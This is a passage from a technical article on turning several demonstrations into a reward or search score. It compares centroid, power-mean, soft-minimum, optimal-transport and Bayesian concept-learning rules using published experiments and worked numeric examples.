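where each $\bar g$ is the centroid of the items with that mark and the designer sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by experiment. Suppose a user starts from a picture with brightness 4, likes two pictures at 8 and 10, and dislikes one at 2. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the new query has a brightness of $2+6.75-0.5=8.25$. The query has moved towards what the user liked and away from what they didn't.

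The method fails for a user who likes both dark and bright pictures. If they like pictures with brightness 0, 2, 8 and 10, the relevant centroid is 5, and repeated rounds pull the query there. The system then shows pictures with brightness 5, which the user marks as irrelevant. If the query, the relevant centroid and the irrelevant centroid are all at 5, and the weights satisfy $\alpha+\beta-\gamma=1$ as above, the query stays at 5 however many times the user rejects these pictures. If the rejected pictures were slightly darker or brighter than 5, the query would move the other way, towards one of the groups the user likes and away from the other.

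Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017, use centroids to classify items from a few labelled examples. The network embeds the examples of each class and averages the embeddings into one prototype per class. It then gives a new item a probability for each class, which falls as the squared distance to that class's prototype grows. Training repeats this on many small classification problems and adjusts the network so that the right prototype tends to be the nearest.

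This training makes the centroid a much better choice than it was for raw brightness. If the training problems put dark and bright versions of a scene in the same class, the network learns to embed them close together, and their average lies among them. In an embedding that wasn't trained for averaging, the average may not lie near the examples. Classification also tolerates more error than scoring for a reward, because an item only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others. A reward model often has no other classes to compare with.

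In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) used a centroid as a goal for reinforcement learning, to teach a robot a task from videos of agents with differently shaped bodies. They first trained an image encoder $\phi$ to match moments across videos. Training takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, then finds that frame's closest match in the first. It penalizes the encoder if this last match is at a different moment from the original frame. Because bodies and speeds differ between the videos, an encoder that does well has to represent how far the task has progressed.

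The goal $g$ is then the average embedding of the last frame of every video, and the reward for a state $s$ is

$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance from the first frames to the goal, which keeps the rewards in a convenient range. In one simulated task, four kinds of agent swept three objects into a marked zone, and the researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations from each. By the identity above, averaging the squared distances to all the final frames would give the same reward up to a constant. Here the compression to one point is reasonable, because every video ends with the same thing achieved, and because the encoder's training draws corresponding moments together.

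Zakka and colleagues report that the reward also worked for agents whose bodies had not appeared in the training videos. In some cases agents learned faster from it than from the true reward for success. Distance guided action better here than it did when Alrasheed and colleagues used general image encoders, probably because XIRL trained its embedding to track progress on this task.

### One source or many

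The combining rules also correspond to different assumptions about how the user produced the demonstrations. Suppose the user had a single target in mind, and each demonstration missed it by random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $s$ in every direction. If the candidate $x$ were the target, the probability of the demonstrations would be

$$P(g_1,\dots,g_k\mid x)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d(x,g_i)^2/2s^2}=e^{-\sum_i d(x,g_i)^2/2s^2}.$$

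Summed squared distance therefore ranks candidates by how well each explains all the demonstrations as attempts at one target. The "and" comes from the product, since one very small factor makes the whole product small. Other positive exponents correspond to other kinds of noise. If the probability of a miss falls exponentially with distance, the matching rule sums the plain distances ($a=1$). If all misses up to some size are equally likely and larger ones never happen, only the farthest demonstration matters.

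The other assumption is that every demonstration marks a place where acceptable items are common. The density of acceptable items is then an average of $k$ Gaussian bumps, one around each demonstration:

$$p(x)\propto\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d(x,g_i)^2/2s^2}.$$

Here the terms are added, so one large term is enough to make the density high. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-2s^2$ turns the density into a *soft minimum* of the squared distances. When $s$ is very small, the result is close to the squared distance to the nearest demonstration. When $s$ is very large, it is close to the average squared distance, and so to the centroid rule. The width $s$ has much the same effect as the exponent in the power mean, but it is measured in the units of the distance, so it needs adjusting whenever the embedding changes. The exponent doesn't need this adjustment, because doubling every distance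 doubles $D_a$.

For the four photographs, a width of 1 makes the density at brightness 1 about 55 times the density at 5. A width of 5 makes the density at 5 about 14% higher than the density at 1. The two densities are equal at a width of about 3.5.

One standard way to choose $s$ is to see how well the other demonstrations predict each one. This means leaving out the photograph at 0, computing its density from those at 2, 8 and 10, doing the same for each of the others, and multiplying the four results. The product has two peaks, at widths of about 2.1 and 4.9, and the first is only about 9% higher. So a width that puts brightness 1 well ahead and a width that puts brightness 5 slightly ahead fit the demonstrations almost equally well. This is the same ambiguity as before, but a designer might treat the width as a technical setting and not realize that it affects which brightness ranks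 higher.

Negative exponents give a rule that resembles the average of bumps, with $1/d^{|a|}$ in place of the Gaussian. But unlike the Gaussian, $1/d^{|a|}$ can't be a probability density, because its integral is infinite for every exponent, either because the peak at the demonstration is too high or because the tail is too thick. FALCON gives a perfect score to an exact copy of a demonstration because the peak there is infinitely high.

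Psychologists have a parallel debate about how people form categories. According to prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, people compare a new bird with a summary of what birds are typically like. According to exemplar theory, they compare it with particular birds they remember. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from 1986, adds up the similarities to all the remembered examples. Similarity falls off steeply with distance, so this rule is effectively a soft minimum.

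People often recognize the average of a category's members easily, even if they have never seen it. Both prototype and exemplar models predict this, the latter because the average of a tight cluster is close to many remembered examples at once. For example, two equal Gaussian bumps merge into a single peak halfway between them when their centres are no more than $2s$ apart. The two theories make different predictions when a category has an empty middle, as the photographs do.

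### Tests in image and data search

Wu and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections, each with one hidden target concept. The first two were artificial sets of points spread evenly over a square. The first had 20,000 points, and the target was everything within 0.5 of either of two centres. The second had 50,000 points, and the target was a ring between 0.5 and 1.5 from the middle. The third collection had 10,992 handwritten digits, each recorded as the position of the pen at eight moments, and the target was the digit 4. The fourth had 1,856 stretches of stock prices, and the target was the flat ones.

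A script simulated the user. In each round it checked at most 20 new items, added the correct ones to the set of good examples, and stopped when none were correct. Wu and colleagues measured precision (the share of returned items that are correct) at ten levels of recall (the share of all correct items that the system has returned). They tried exponents of $-\infty$, −100, −10, −5, −2, 2 and 5.

Negative exponents did better than positive ones. The exact negative value made little difference, and none was best for every collection. Wu and colleagues judged the nearest-distance rule "too strict", probably because an item close to several examples scores no better than one equally close to a single example. With one moderately negative exponent, precision reached at least 80% at 50% recall on all four concepts within ten rounds. PyPI's *Python implementation of FALCON* uses −5 by default and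 lists it as the original paper's recommended value.

An "or" rule easily wins on the two circles, because that concept has two parts by construction. The ring is a single connected concept, but its centroid falls in the hole. A centroid exactly in the middle would return about 2,450 wrong points before the first right one. Its precision over the ten recall levels would still average 76%, because the ring is eight times as large as the hole and most of the later results are correct. A person scrolling through results might tolerate that average, but the ranking would be useless as a reward, because training moves towards the top-ranked points, which are all wrong.

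Razente and colleagues tested the power mean on 12,000 photographs of 1,000 small objects, with each object photographed under 12 colours of light. They described each picture by a colour histogram of 256 numbers and used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between those numbers. A picture counted as correct if it showed the same object as the query. For each of 100 randomly chosen queries, the system retrieved 300 pictures, added the correct ones as further examples, and repeated this twice more.

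| Method | Precision at 76% recall | With rejected pictures as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 2 | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| Exponent 1 | 85.2% | 76.9% |
| Exponent 1/2 | 90.5% | 81.7% |
| Exponent 1/4 | 93.4% | 85.8% |
| Rocchio, best setting | 77.8% | 73.8% |

Each object has 12 pictures, so 76% recall means finding about nine of them. At these levels of precision, a user would look through roughly ten pictures to find those nine when the exponent is 1/4, and nearly twelve when it is 2. Precision rose each time the exponent fell. Razente and colleagues didn't test negative exponents, so their results don't show where the improvement stops.

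The exponent of 2 did about as well as Rocchio's method, as the centroid identity suggests it should, although that identity is exact only for Euclidean distance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Rocchio's method. The paper gives the values of $\beta$ but not of $\alpha$, and if the weights add up to more than 1, the new query has larger numbers than any real histogram. This would matter with Manhattan distance but not with cosine distance.

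In the runs in the second column, the system also used some wrong pictures from its results as negative examples, with a weight of −0.5 in the power mean. Precision was lower for every method, which is less expected. With the power mean, it may have dropped because a negative weight improves a candidate's score the farther it is from the rejected picture in any direction, including away from everything the user liked.

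Each query in this test had one intended concept, a particular object, so the main result is not evidence that people have several looks in mind. Red light and blue light shift a colour histogram so much that pictures of the same object end up scattered, with pictures of other objects in between. An embedding that was insensitive to the colour of the light would bring the pictures of the same object together, and the advantage of small exponents would probably shrink. A good choice of exponent therefore depends on the embedding as well as on the user.

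*Evidence combination for multi-point query learning in content-based image retrieval*, however, compared three ways of merging the scores for several examples and found no general advantage over a single query point. The better approach depended on the type of query, and the performance of the merged scores depended heavily on the settings.

Averaging helps when the concept forms one cluster. Each demonstration has peculiarities that the user doesn't care about, and in an embedding with hundreds of numbers these can make up much of the distance. If they are independent across demonstrations, averaging four demonstrations halves their typical size. The nearest-distance rule keeps them in full, so a candidate can score well by sharing an accidental feature of one photograph. Even a candidate close to a faulty demonstration scores as well under this rule as one equally close to a good demonstration.

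### Averaging over the best matches

Another compromise between averaging and taking the nearest demonstration is to average over only some of the distances. Feifei Li and colleagues propose this for databases. The user picks a fraction of the examples, say 50%, and the system looks for the item that is closest to any half of them, whichever half that is.

For the photographs, averaging the two shortest distances gives 1 for brightness 1 and 3 for brightness 5. Averaging the three shortest gives 3 and 3.67. The picture at 5 has the shorter average only when all four distances are included. The fraction is easier to interpret than an exponent because it is the share of the demonstrations that a candidate has to resemble. Unlike the trimming that statisticians use against outliers, leaving out the longest distances can exclude different demonstrations for different candidates, so a faulty demonstration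 can still count as a close match.

*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to choose training data for robots. The method, PICKER, starts with a few demonstrations of a new task and thousands of old demonstrations of other tasks. It compares each moment of an old demonstration with every moment of the new ones, and gives a pair a high score if the robot's control program represents the two situations similarly and makes errors in the same direction in both. It then averages the scores of the 64 best matches.

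Jeong and colleagues reject both simpler rules. They argue that averaging over all moments of the new task would dilute the score of a moment from an old demonstration that is useful for only a few of them, and that taking the single best match would make the score depend on just one moment.

They also show exactly how the dilution works when the new demonstrations cover several tasks. Suppose a candidate has usefulness $u$ for the $n_j$ moments that belong to task $j$ and none for the rest of the $n$ moments. The full average is

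$$\frac{n_j}{n}\,u,$$

so candidates for a task with long demonstrations get higher scores than equally useful candidates for a task with short ones. If one task supplies 100 of 1,000 moments and another supplies 300, the full average makes the second kind of candidate look three times as useful. The average over the best 64 is $u$ in both cases. The same would happen to a user who gave a system one dark photograph and three bright ones. An average over all four would favour bright pictures simply because there are more of them, which is right if the numbers reflect how much the user likes each look and wrong if they don't.

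This is a good argument, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test it by varying the number of matches. PICKER had the highest average success rate in four of five settings, and QoQ, which uses the single best match, did worse than PICKER in all five. But QoQ also measures similarity differently, by comparing how two examples would change a trained model, so the gap can't be attributed to the combining rule. The paper also includes several simple image-matching methods, including one that keeps each frame's best match and another that compares average embeddings. These use different image encoders, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule either. The experiment is also about choosing training data, while a reward has to score what the robot does.

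### What scores highest

The search tests only ranked existing items. Training on a reward moves a system towards the highest-scoring candidate, so it matters which candidate each rule ranks first.

With $a=2$ it is the centroid, which is likely to be a typical and acceptable item if the demonstrations form one cluster, but can otherwise be something the user would never accept. In one of Wu and colleagues' searches, for handwritten 3s and 6s, FALCON with a negative exponent returned some of each. A system trained towards the centroid would aim for a shape that slightly resembles both digits but is neither.

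With a negative exponent, the demonstrations themselves get a perfect score. A search engine can leave them out of its results, but a language model trained to maximize this score from six old emails would tend to write one of the six again. An exact copy may be all the user wants when the goal is an end state such as a tidy table, but it's a failure for anything creative.

A threshold reward avoids this, because a copy earns no more than any other candidate close enough to a demonstration. But the designer has to choose the threshold, and a learner that starts far from every demonstration gets no guidance towards one. The soft minimum can also avoid copying, depending on its width. With a width of 2, the bumps around the photographs at 0 and 2 merge into one peak very close to brightness 1, and those around 8 and 10 merge into one very close to 9. The highest-scoring pictures are then a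 new dark one and a new bright one. With a width of 0.5, the bumps stay separate and the system copies the demonstrations again.

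## Demonstrations that are sequences of behaviour

A photograph has one embedding, so its distance from a candidate is a single number. A recording of someone guiding a robot arm has an embedding for every moment, and so does the robot's own attempt. Zakka and colleagues avoided this complication by keeping only the last frame of each video, which works if the user cares only about the end state. If the user also cares how the robot gets there, the system has to combine distances first over the moments within each demonstration and then over the demonstrations.

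The moments within a demonstration and the demonstrations themselves usually need opposite rules. A good attempt should go through every stage of a demonstration, so the moments need something like an "and". If the user has shown alternatives, an attempt doesn't have to resemble every demonstration, so the demonstrations may need an "or". Many failures of these rewards come from applying an "or" to the moments or an "and" to the demonstrations.

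### From moments to a reward

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, where a state is whatever the system records at one moment, such as a camera image or the positions of the joints. Let $s_1,\dots,s_T$ be the states of the robot's attempt and $e_1,\dots,e_m$ the states of one demonstration. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, write a whole family of rewards in one form:

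$$r(s_i)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\,d(s_i,e_j).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much the demonstration's $j$-th moment counts when the system scores the attempt's $i$-th moment. Dong and colleagues compare four ways to set the weights.

Min-Dist is the simplest. It gives all the weight to the nearest state in the demonstration, regardless of when it occurred, so the reward is minus the distance to that state.

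*Optimal transport* measures how far apart two sets of points are by the cheapest matching between them. We can picture the attempt's states as $T$ equal piles of sand with a total weight of 1, and the demonstration's states as $m$ equal holes. A plan $\Gamma$ specifies how much sand $\Gamma_{ij}$ goes from pile $i$ to hole $j$, and the best plan minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,d(s_i,e_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1T,\quad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1m .$$

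The entries of the best transport plan are the weights on the distances between moments of the attempt and moments of the demonstration. Every moment of the demonstration has to be matched, so no part of it can be ignored. Most systems add a term that spreads the plan out, which makes it much faster to compute. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too much spreading obscures the structure of the task. In the extreme, every moment of the attempt matches every moment of the demonstration equally, and the reward depends only on the average distance.

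Plain optimal transport ignores the order of states. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a demonstration that waits and then moves. An attempt that moves and then goes back contains the same states equally often, so it gets a perfect score. The paper's variant, TemporalOT, lets each moment of the attempt match only moments of the demonstration within a fixed number of steps. It also averages the distance over several consecutive pairs of states, which helps to distinguish a gripper closing from one opening.

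Dong and colleagues introduce Seg-Match, which takes timing into account with less computation. It divides the demonstration into consecutive segments, one for each moment of the attempt, and compares each moment only with the nearest state in its own segment. If the demonstration has 200 moments and the attempt has 100, each segment contains two states. If both have 100, it compares them moment by moment. If the demonstration is shorter than the attempt, it compares the leftover moments with the demonstration's last state, so the robot does best by finishing on time and staying in that state.

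Suppose a gripper moves to positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 along a tabletop during a demonstration. The table below shows the average cost per moment for each of four attempts, where a lower cost means a higher reward. The TemporalOT figures use a limit of one step and omit the method's other refinements.

| Attempt | Min-Dist | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | Seg-Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 (perfect copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
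| 0, 0, 0, 0 (never moves) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 (backwards) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (half speed) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Min-Dist gives a perfect score to a gripper that never moves, because its position always matches the demonstration's first state, and ranks it above one that completes half the journey. Optimal transport avoids this because three quarters of the mass would have to move to positions the gripper never reached, but it gives a perfect score to a gripper that visits the demonstration's positions in reverse order. Zhu and colleagues describe how to fix this without a time limit, by matching pairs of consecutive states instead of single states. The reversed gripper's move from 6 to 4 then has no match in a demonstration that only moves up.

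Optimal transport also gives the same state different rewards in different attempts. Position 0 has a transport cost of 0 in the perfect copy, but an average transport cost of 3 in the attempt that never moves. Fu and colleagues warn that this can make training less stable, because reinforcement learning usually relies on rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

TemporalOT and Seg-Match have a different weakness because both rely on the robot moving at about the demonstrator's speed. If the robot pauses briefly and then does everything correctly, strict moment-by-moment matching lowers its reward for as long as the robot is behind. For a user who doesn't care about speed, timing is one more irrelevant feature that affects the distance.

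### Pooling, averaging or keeping the best

With several demonstrations, the system can pool their states into one set, merge the demonstrations into an average trajectory, or score the attempt against each one separately and keep the best score.

The usual average is a *barycentre*, the set of points with the smallest total transport distance (usually squared) to the demonstrations. It is the equivalent for trajectories of the centroid for single items. For positions on a line, we can find the barycentre by sorting each demonstration's states, then averaging the lowest ones together, the second lowest together, and so on.

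Suppose a user guides a robot past a vase twice, once 10 cm to its left and once 10 cm to its right. The table gives the average sideways distance in centimetres, measured by optimal transport, for three attempts.

| Attempt | Pooled | Barycentre | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the left | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goes straight at the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Spends half the time on each side | 0 | 10 | 10 |

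Each method gives a perfect score to a different attempt. Pooling gives it to a robot that divides its time between the two sides, because every state in the pool must receive its share of the mass. The barycentre gives it to a path through the vase, just as the centroid of the dark and bright photographs has a brightness the user never showed. Only the best match gives a perfect score to something the user did.

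The barycentre makes more sense when the demonstrations are variations on one way of doing a task. In *On Combining Expert Demonstrations in Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Sebag, Cohen and Deisenroth (2023) compared it with pooling on two simple control problems, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. For each problem, they collected demonstrations from five experts whose pendulum or pole had different lengths, and from five more whose pendulum or cart had different masses, giving four tests. One version of their method pooled the five experts' states and drew a sample as long as a single demonstration. The other compared the learner with all five experts at once, which in theory is equivalent to comparing it with their barycentre. Over ten runs per test, the average reward was higher with the barycentre in all four, and the pooled version was less stable.

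The pooled version also discarded four fifths of the states, so some of its disadvantage may come from the sampling. A more serious limitation is that all the experts shared a goal and differed only in the physics of their equipment. An average suits such experts, especially in the pendulum tests, where the experts' pendulums had an average length of 1.04 and an average mass of 1.14, close to the learner's value of 1 for both. Zhu and colleagues present the barycentre as a way to avoid the blurring that pooling causes when demonstrations differ substantially. That holds for differences like those in Sebag and colleagues' tests, but not for the vase, where the barycentre averages two good routes into one that hits it. Sebag and colleagues also didn't compare either method with keeping the best match.

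### Four rules on 32 benchmarks

Dong and colleagues tested the four sets of weights on 32 benchmarks. In 23 of them, learning was *offline*, meaning the system computed a reward for every state in a fixed dataset of recorded attempts and trained on the result without making any attempts itself. The researchers used the attempt with the highest true score as the demonstration and removed the true rewards from the data. In the other nine, learning was *online*, so the robot had to collect its own experience.

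Nine of the offline datasets involve simulated robots that run or hop. The table gives total scores over these nine, where 100 per dataset is roughly expert level. IQL and ReBRAC are offline learning algorithms, and ReBRAC is the stronger of the two.

| Rule | IQL, cosine distance | IQL, Euclidean distance | ReBRAC, default settings | ReBRAC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 661.6 | 698.2 | 728.6 | 752.5 |
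| TemporalOT | 695.3 | 660.2 | 731.4 | 759.1 |
| Seg-Match | 708.7 | 690.5 | 680.4 | 758.9 |
| Min-Dist | 679.3 | 692.3 | 748.4 | 758.1 |
| True reward | 709.1 | 709.1 | 796.2 | 796.2 |

With ReBRAC tuned, all four rules score within 1% of one another. Dong and colleagues conclude that nearness alone provides most of the useful signal offline, and that more complicated rules add little when the learning algorithm is good. But this result is less relevant to a user who has only a demonstration, because the researchers tried 25 combinations of two settings for each rule and dataset and reported the best, which requires a true score. With the default settings, the totals ranged from 680 to 748, with Min-Dist highest. More than half of Seg-Match's drop came from a single dataset, where its score fell from 44 to 2.

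The choice of distance mattered as much as the choice of rule. With IQL and cosine distance, plain optimal transport had the lowest total and TemporalOT the second highest. With Euclidean distance, plain optimal transport had the highest total and TemporalOT the lowest. The ranking of the rules under one distance may therefore not hold under another.

The other 14 offline datasets are of limited use for comparing the rules. In six of them, a robot hand has to open a door, use a hammer or move an object. IQL scored below 4 out of 100 on these with every rule and with the true reward. In another six, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. Min-Dist had the highest total there, at 404, compared with 383 to 385 for the other rules and 390 for the true reward.

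Min-Dist probably does well offline because these learning algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. If no robot in the data stood still, a robot can't learn to collect a perfect score by standing still. Running is also repetitive, so any state from a good stride is good whenever it occurs. Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much less closely a robot follows the demonstration when it trains with Min-Dist instead of optimal transport, and they expect the difference to be small if the recorded attempts are nearly all poor or nearly all expert. But they measure closeness by the optimal-transport reward, so the result doesn't guarantee success at the task.

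The nine online tasks come from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The system had two demonstrations of each task and kept the rewards from whichever one matched an attempt better. After a million steps of training in this online setting, where the robot can stand still, Min-Dist had a success rate of zero on every task.

The other rules all produced some success. Their success percentages, summed over the nine tasks, were 391.9 for optimal transport, 449.6 for TemporalOT and 439.5 for Seg-Match, out of a possible 900. The Seg-Match total was 413.4 without some smoothing of the rewards over time. Training on the true reward, which the robot receives only when it solves the task, reached 187.6. It did better on two tasks and worse on the other seven, so two demonstrations were usually more helpful than an exact test of success.

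Dong and colleagues conclude that time constraints are essential online, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Plain optimal transport has no time constraint and still reached 87% of TemporalOT's total. About three quarters of the gap comes from two tasks, door locking and basketball, on which optimal transport's results varied widely between runs. Unlike Min-Dist, the other three rules penalize skipping parts of the demonstration, so a robot that stays at the start loses reward under all three.

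Time constraints helped much more in the original tests by Fu and colleagues, which used the same nine tasks and also two demonstrations of each. TemporalOT succeeded 61% of the time on average, and plain optimal transport succeeded 36% of the time in the better of its two settings. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison, the averages were 50% and 44%. They had to record new demonstrations for seven of the tasks and found that the programs producing them sometimes performed poorly, which may explain part of the difference.

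### When more demonstrations make the reward worse

Dong and colleagues also repeated the offline tests with 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations, using IQL. They scored each recorded attempt against every demonstration separately and kept the rewards from the demonstration that gave the highest total. As the number of demonstrations rose, performance held up with TemporalOT and Seg-Match but declined with Min-Dist and plain optimal transport.

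They attribute the decline to phase mismatch, which happens when a state is close to one from the wrong stage of a demonstration. Suppose a user shows a robot how to put a cup on a shelf. The demonstration ends with the gripper empty and next to the shelf. A robot that goes straight to the shelf without the cup comes close to this final state, so Min-Dist gives it a high reward even though it has skipped the task.

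Each extra demonstration adds states that an attempt can match by accident. With 20 demonstrations of 1,000 moments each, Min-Dist compares each state of an attempt with 20,000 states, while Seg-Match compares it with only 20 if the attempt is equally long. Scoring an attempt only by the demonstration it matches best may make this worse. An extra demonstration can raise an attempt's best score but never lower it, and a poor attempt has more room to improve than a good one, so the scores of good and bad attempts can move closer together.

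This explanation is plausible, but Dong and colleagues didn't measure how often a match came from the wrong phase. It also fits some of their tasks better than others. For a running robot, elapsed time is a poor guide to phase, because two robots at step 500 may be on opposite feet. The quality of the demonstrations may also have contributed, since the researchers added them from highest true score to lowest, and the later ones were often worse. But all four rules used the same demonstrations, so a drop in quality alone can't explain why only the rules that ignore time declined.

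Comparing attempts with more demonstrations also takes longer. On one maze dataset, computing the rewards from 20 demonstrations took 48 minutes with optimal transport and 58 minutes with TemporalOT, while training took 20 minutes.

### Comparing movements instead of single states

A short stretch of movement reveals more about the phase of a task than a single state does. Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compare 32 consecutive steps of the robot's behaviour with eight segments of the same length, drawn at random from eight demonstrations. They compute an optimal-transport cost $\ell_k$ for each segment and give it the weight

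$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\ell_k/\beta}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\ell_j/\beta}},\qquad \beta=0.5.$$

If there were only two segments, with costs of 1 and 2, they would get 88% and 12% of the weight. This is a soft version of keeping only the best match. The choice applies to just one stretch of behaviour, so the robot can follow one demonstration for a while and then another.

To check whether FOCUS finds the right phase, Cândido Ramos and colleagues paired each of several stretches of expert movement with a segment that was half a stride off, the largest possible mismatch. They then added seven random segments as candidates and chose the one with the lowest cost. The average phase error fell by a factor of about three to five. A random segment would be about a quarter of a stride off on average, so choosing at random would have roughly halved the error, and the matching accounts for the rest. In Dong and colleagues'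 tests, by contrast, extra demonstrations seem to have increased phase errors. The results may differ because FOCUS compares stretches of movement, which are harder to match by accident.

On four simulated tasks, two versions of FOCUS with optimal transport reached between 82% and 99% of the expert's score. A version that compared segments moment by moment reached 95% on the easiest task but only 46% to 60% on the others. Optimal transport was much more useful here than in Dong and colleagues' offline tests, probably because a random segment rarely starts at exactly the right moment, and a moment-by-moment comparison penalizes the offset.

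All eight demonstrations of each task came from trained programs with the same goal, and every task was a form of running, walking or hopping. In a task with a beginning and an end, a robot could match short stretches well and still leave out a stage or do the stages in the wrong order. Cândido Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this and add that random sampling can underrepresent brief stages. *ReGIL* (2026) also rewards a robot for matching part of a demonstration. The method could search several demonstrations, but the researchers tested it with only one.

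Instead of comparing the robot with individual demonstrations, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, train a single model on many successful ones. From recent images and a written goal, the model predicts how the embedding should change over the next few moments. The reward compares this prediction with the change that actually occurs. If $a$ is the cosine similarity between the two changes and $\rho$ is the ratio of their lengths, the reward is

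$$R=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m),\qquad m=e^{-|\log\rho|},$$

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. A robot that moves in the predicted direction but only half as far has $a=1$ and $m=0.5$, so it scores 0.35. One that moves backwards at the right speed scores −1. One that stands still scores about −0.3, however closely its state resembles a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues report that this reward separates successful attempts from failures better than rewards that estimate progress from how advanced a state looks.

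Scoring movements doesn't solve the problem of the vase, however, because the model makes only one prediction for each situation. If the demonstrations pass the vase on both sides, the prediction at the point where the routes divide can match at most one route, so a robot that takes the other loses reward there. Once the robot has chosen a side, the recent images show which one, and the model can predict movements along that route.

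## What the number and spread of the demonstrations imply

If a user adds four more photographs with the same brightness values as the first four, every candidate's score stays the same under any power mean, because duplicating every distance changes neither the average nor the shortest and longest distances. But eight examples are better evidence than four, because a user who likes any brightness could easily choose one dark photograph but would be unlikely to choose eight dark ones and no bright ones.

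Bayesian concept learning, the main alternative to combining distances, takes such coincidences into account. The system lists the concepts a user might have in mind and calculates how well each one explains the whole set of demonstrations. It then scores a candidate by the total probability of the concepts that include it.

### The number game

The standard illustration is the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in the late 1990s. Someone thinks of a concept such as "even numbers" or "powers of two" and shows a player a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to it. The player then judges which other numbers belong.

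As before, Bayes' rule multiplies each concept's prior $P(C)$ by its likelihood $P(g_1,\dots,g_k\mid C)$. Suppose the person draws each example at random from the concept, and write $|C|$ for the number of members. Each member then has a chance of $1/|C|$ of appearing on each draw, so

$$P(g_1,\dots,g_k\mid C)=\begin{cases}1/|C|^k & \text{if } C \text{ contains every example}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

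This is the *size principle*. Among concepts that contain all the examples, smaller ones gain credit with each further example.

If the examples are 2 and 8, both "powers of two" and "even numbers" fit. There are six powers of two in the game (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers, so the likelihoods are $1/6^2$ and $1/50^2$, a ratio of about 69 to 1 in favor of powers of two. If the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, because someone drawing from the even numbers would hardly ever produce four powers of two in a row.

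The likelihood alone isn't enough to identify the intended concept. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members and makes the four examples about five times as likely as "powers of two" does. We reject it only because it seems so implausible beforehand, which the prior $P(C)$ has to reflect.

The system doesn't have to settle on one concept. The probability that a candidate $x$ is acceptable is the sum over all concepts that contain it:

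$$P(x \text{ acceptable}\mid g_1,\dots,g_k)=\sum_{C\,:\,x\in C}P(C\mid g_1,\dots,g_k).$$

The table uses four concepts with equal priors: powers of two, even numbers, the numbers from 2 to 8, and all the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Candidate | Nearest example, {2, 8} | Probability, {2, 8} | Nearest example, {2, 8, 16, 64} | Probability, {2, 8, 16, 64} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 away | 100% | 2 away | 100% |
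| 5 | 3 away | 42% | 3 away | 0.001% |
| 10 | 2 away | 1% | 2 away | 0.02% |
| 32 | 24 away | 58% | 16 away | 100% |

After two examples, "2 to 8" is nearly as likely as "powers of two" because the range has only seven members. The examples 16 and 64 rule it out, and the probability for 5 drops sharply although its distance to the nearest example hasn't changed. The nearest-example rule ranks 10 ahead of 32 in both cases. An embedding that heavily weights being a power of two would reverse this ranking, but its designer would have to foresee the concept.

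### More examples, wider examples

Spread matters for the same reason as number. Suppose a shopper shows lamps between 40 and 50 cm tall, and the possible concepts are ranges of height. The narrowest range that covers the lamps has a width of $w=10$. Compared with it, a range that is wider by $\delta$ has a relative likelihood of

$$\left(\frac{w}{w+\delta}\right)^k.$$

For a range 10 cm wider, this is 1/4 after two lamps and 1/256 after eight. If the two lamps were 20 and 60 cm tall instead, it would be 0.64. More examples within the same range should therefore make the system stricter about anything outside it, and more widely spread examples should make it more lenient.

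Additional demonstrations can move a distance rule's score in the wrong direction. Suppose brightness takes whole values from 0 to 10 and every range of values is equally plausible beforehand. After one photograph at brightness 4, the chance that the user would accept brightness 8 is 26%. Two more photographs at 5 reduce it to 12%, because three pictures so close together suggest a narrow range. But 8 is closer to 5 than to 4, so every power mean except the farthest-distance rule now gives the picture at 8 a better score, and the farthest-distance score stays the same.

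Counting coincidences also helps when a few examples agree on many features by luck. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent features, each either high or low, and acceptable items are evenly divided on every feature the user doesn't care about. Four examples will all agree on about 96 of those features by chance. Requiring a particular value of a feature halves the concept, so four agreeing examples favour that requirement by $2^4=16$ to 1. With a prior of 1%, the probability that the user cares about the feature rises to only 14%. After eight agreeing examples it is 72%. MindReader's weights, in contrast, depend on how much the examples vary, not on how many there are.

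### How did the user choose the examples?

All these figures depend on *strong sampling*, in which the user draws the examples at random from the concept. Under *weak sampling*, the examples are drawn independently of the concept and happen to fit it. Every concept that contains them then has the same likelihood, whatever its size, so further examples don't favor smaller concepts.

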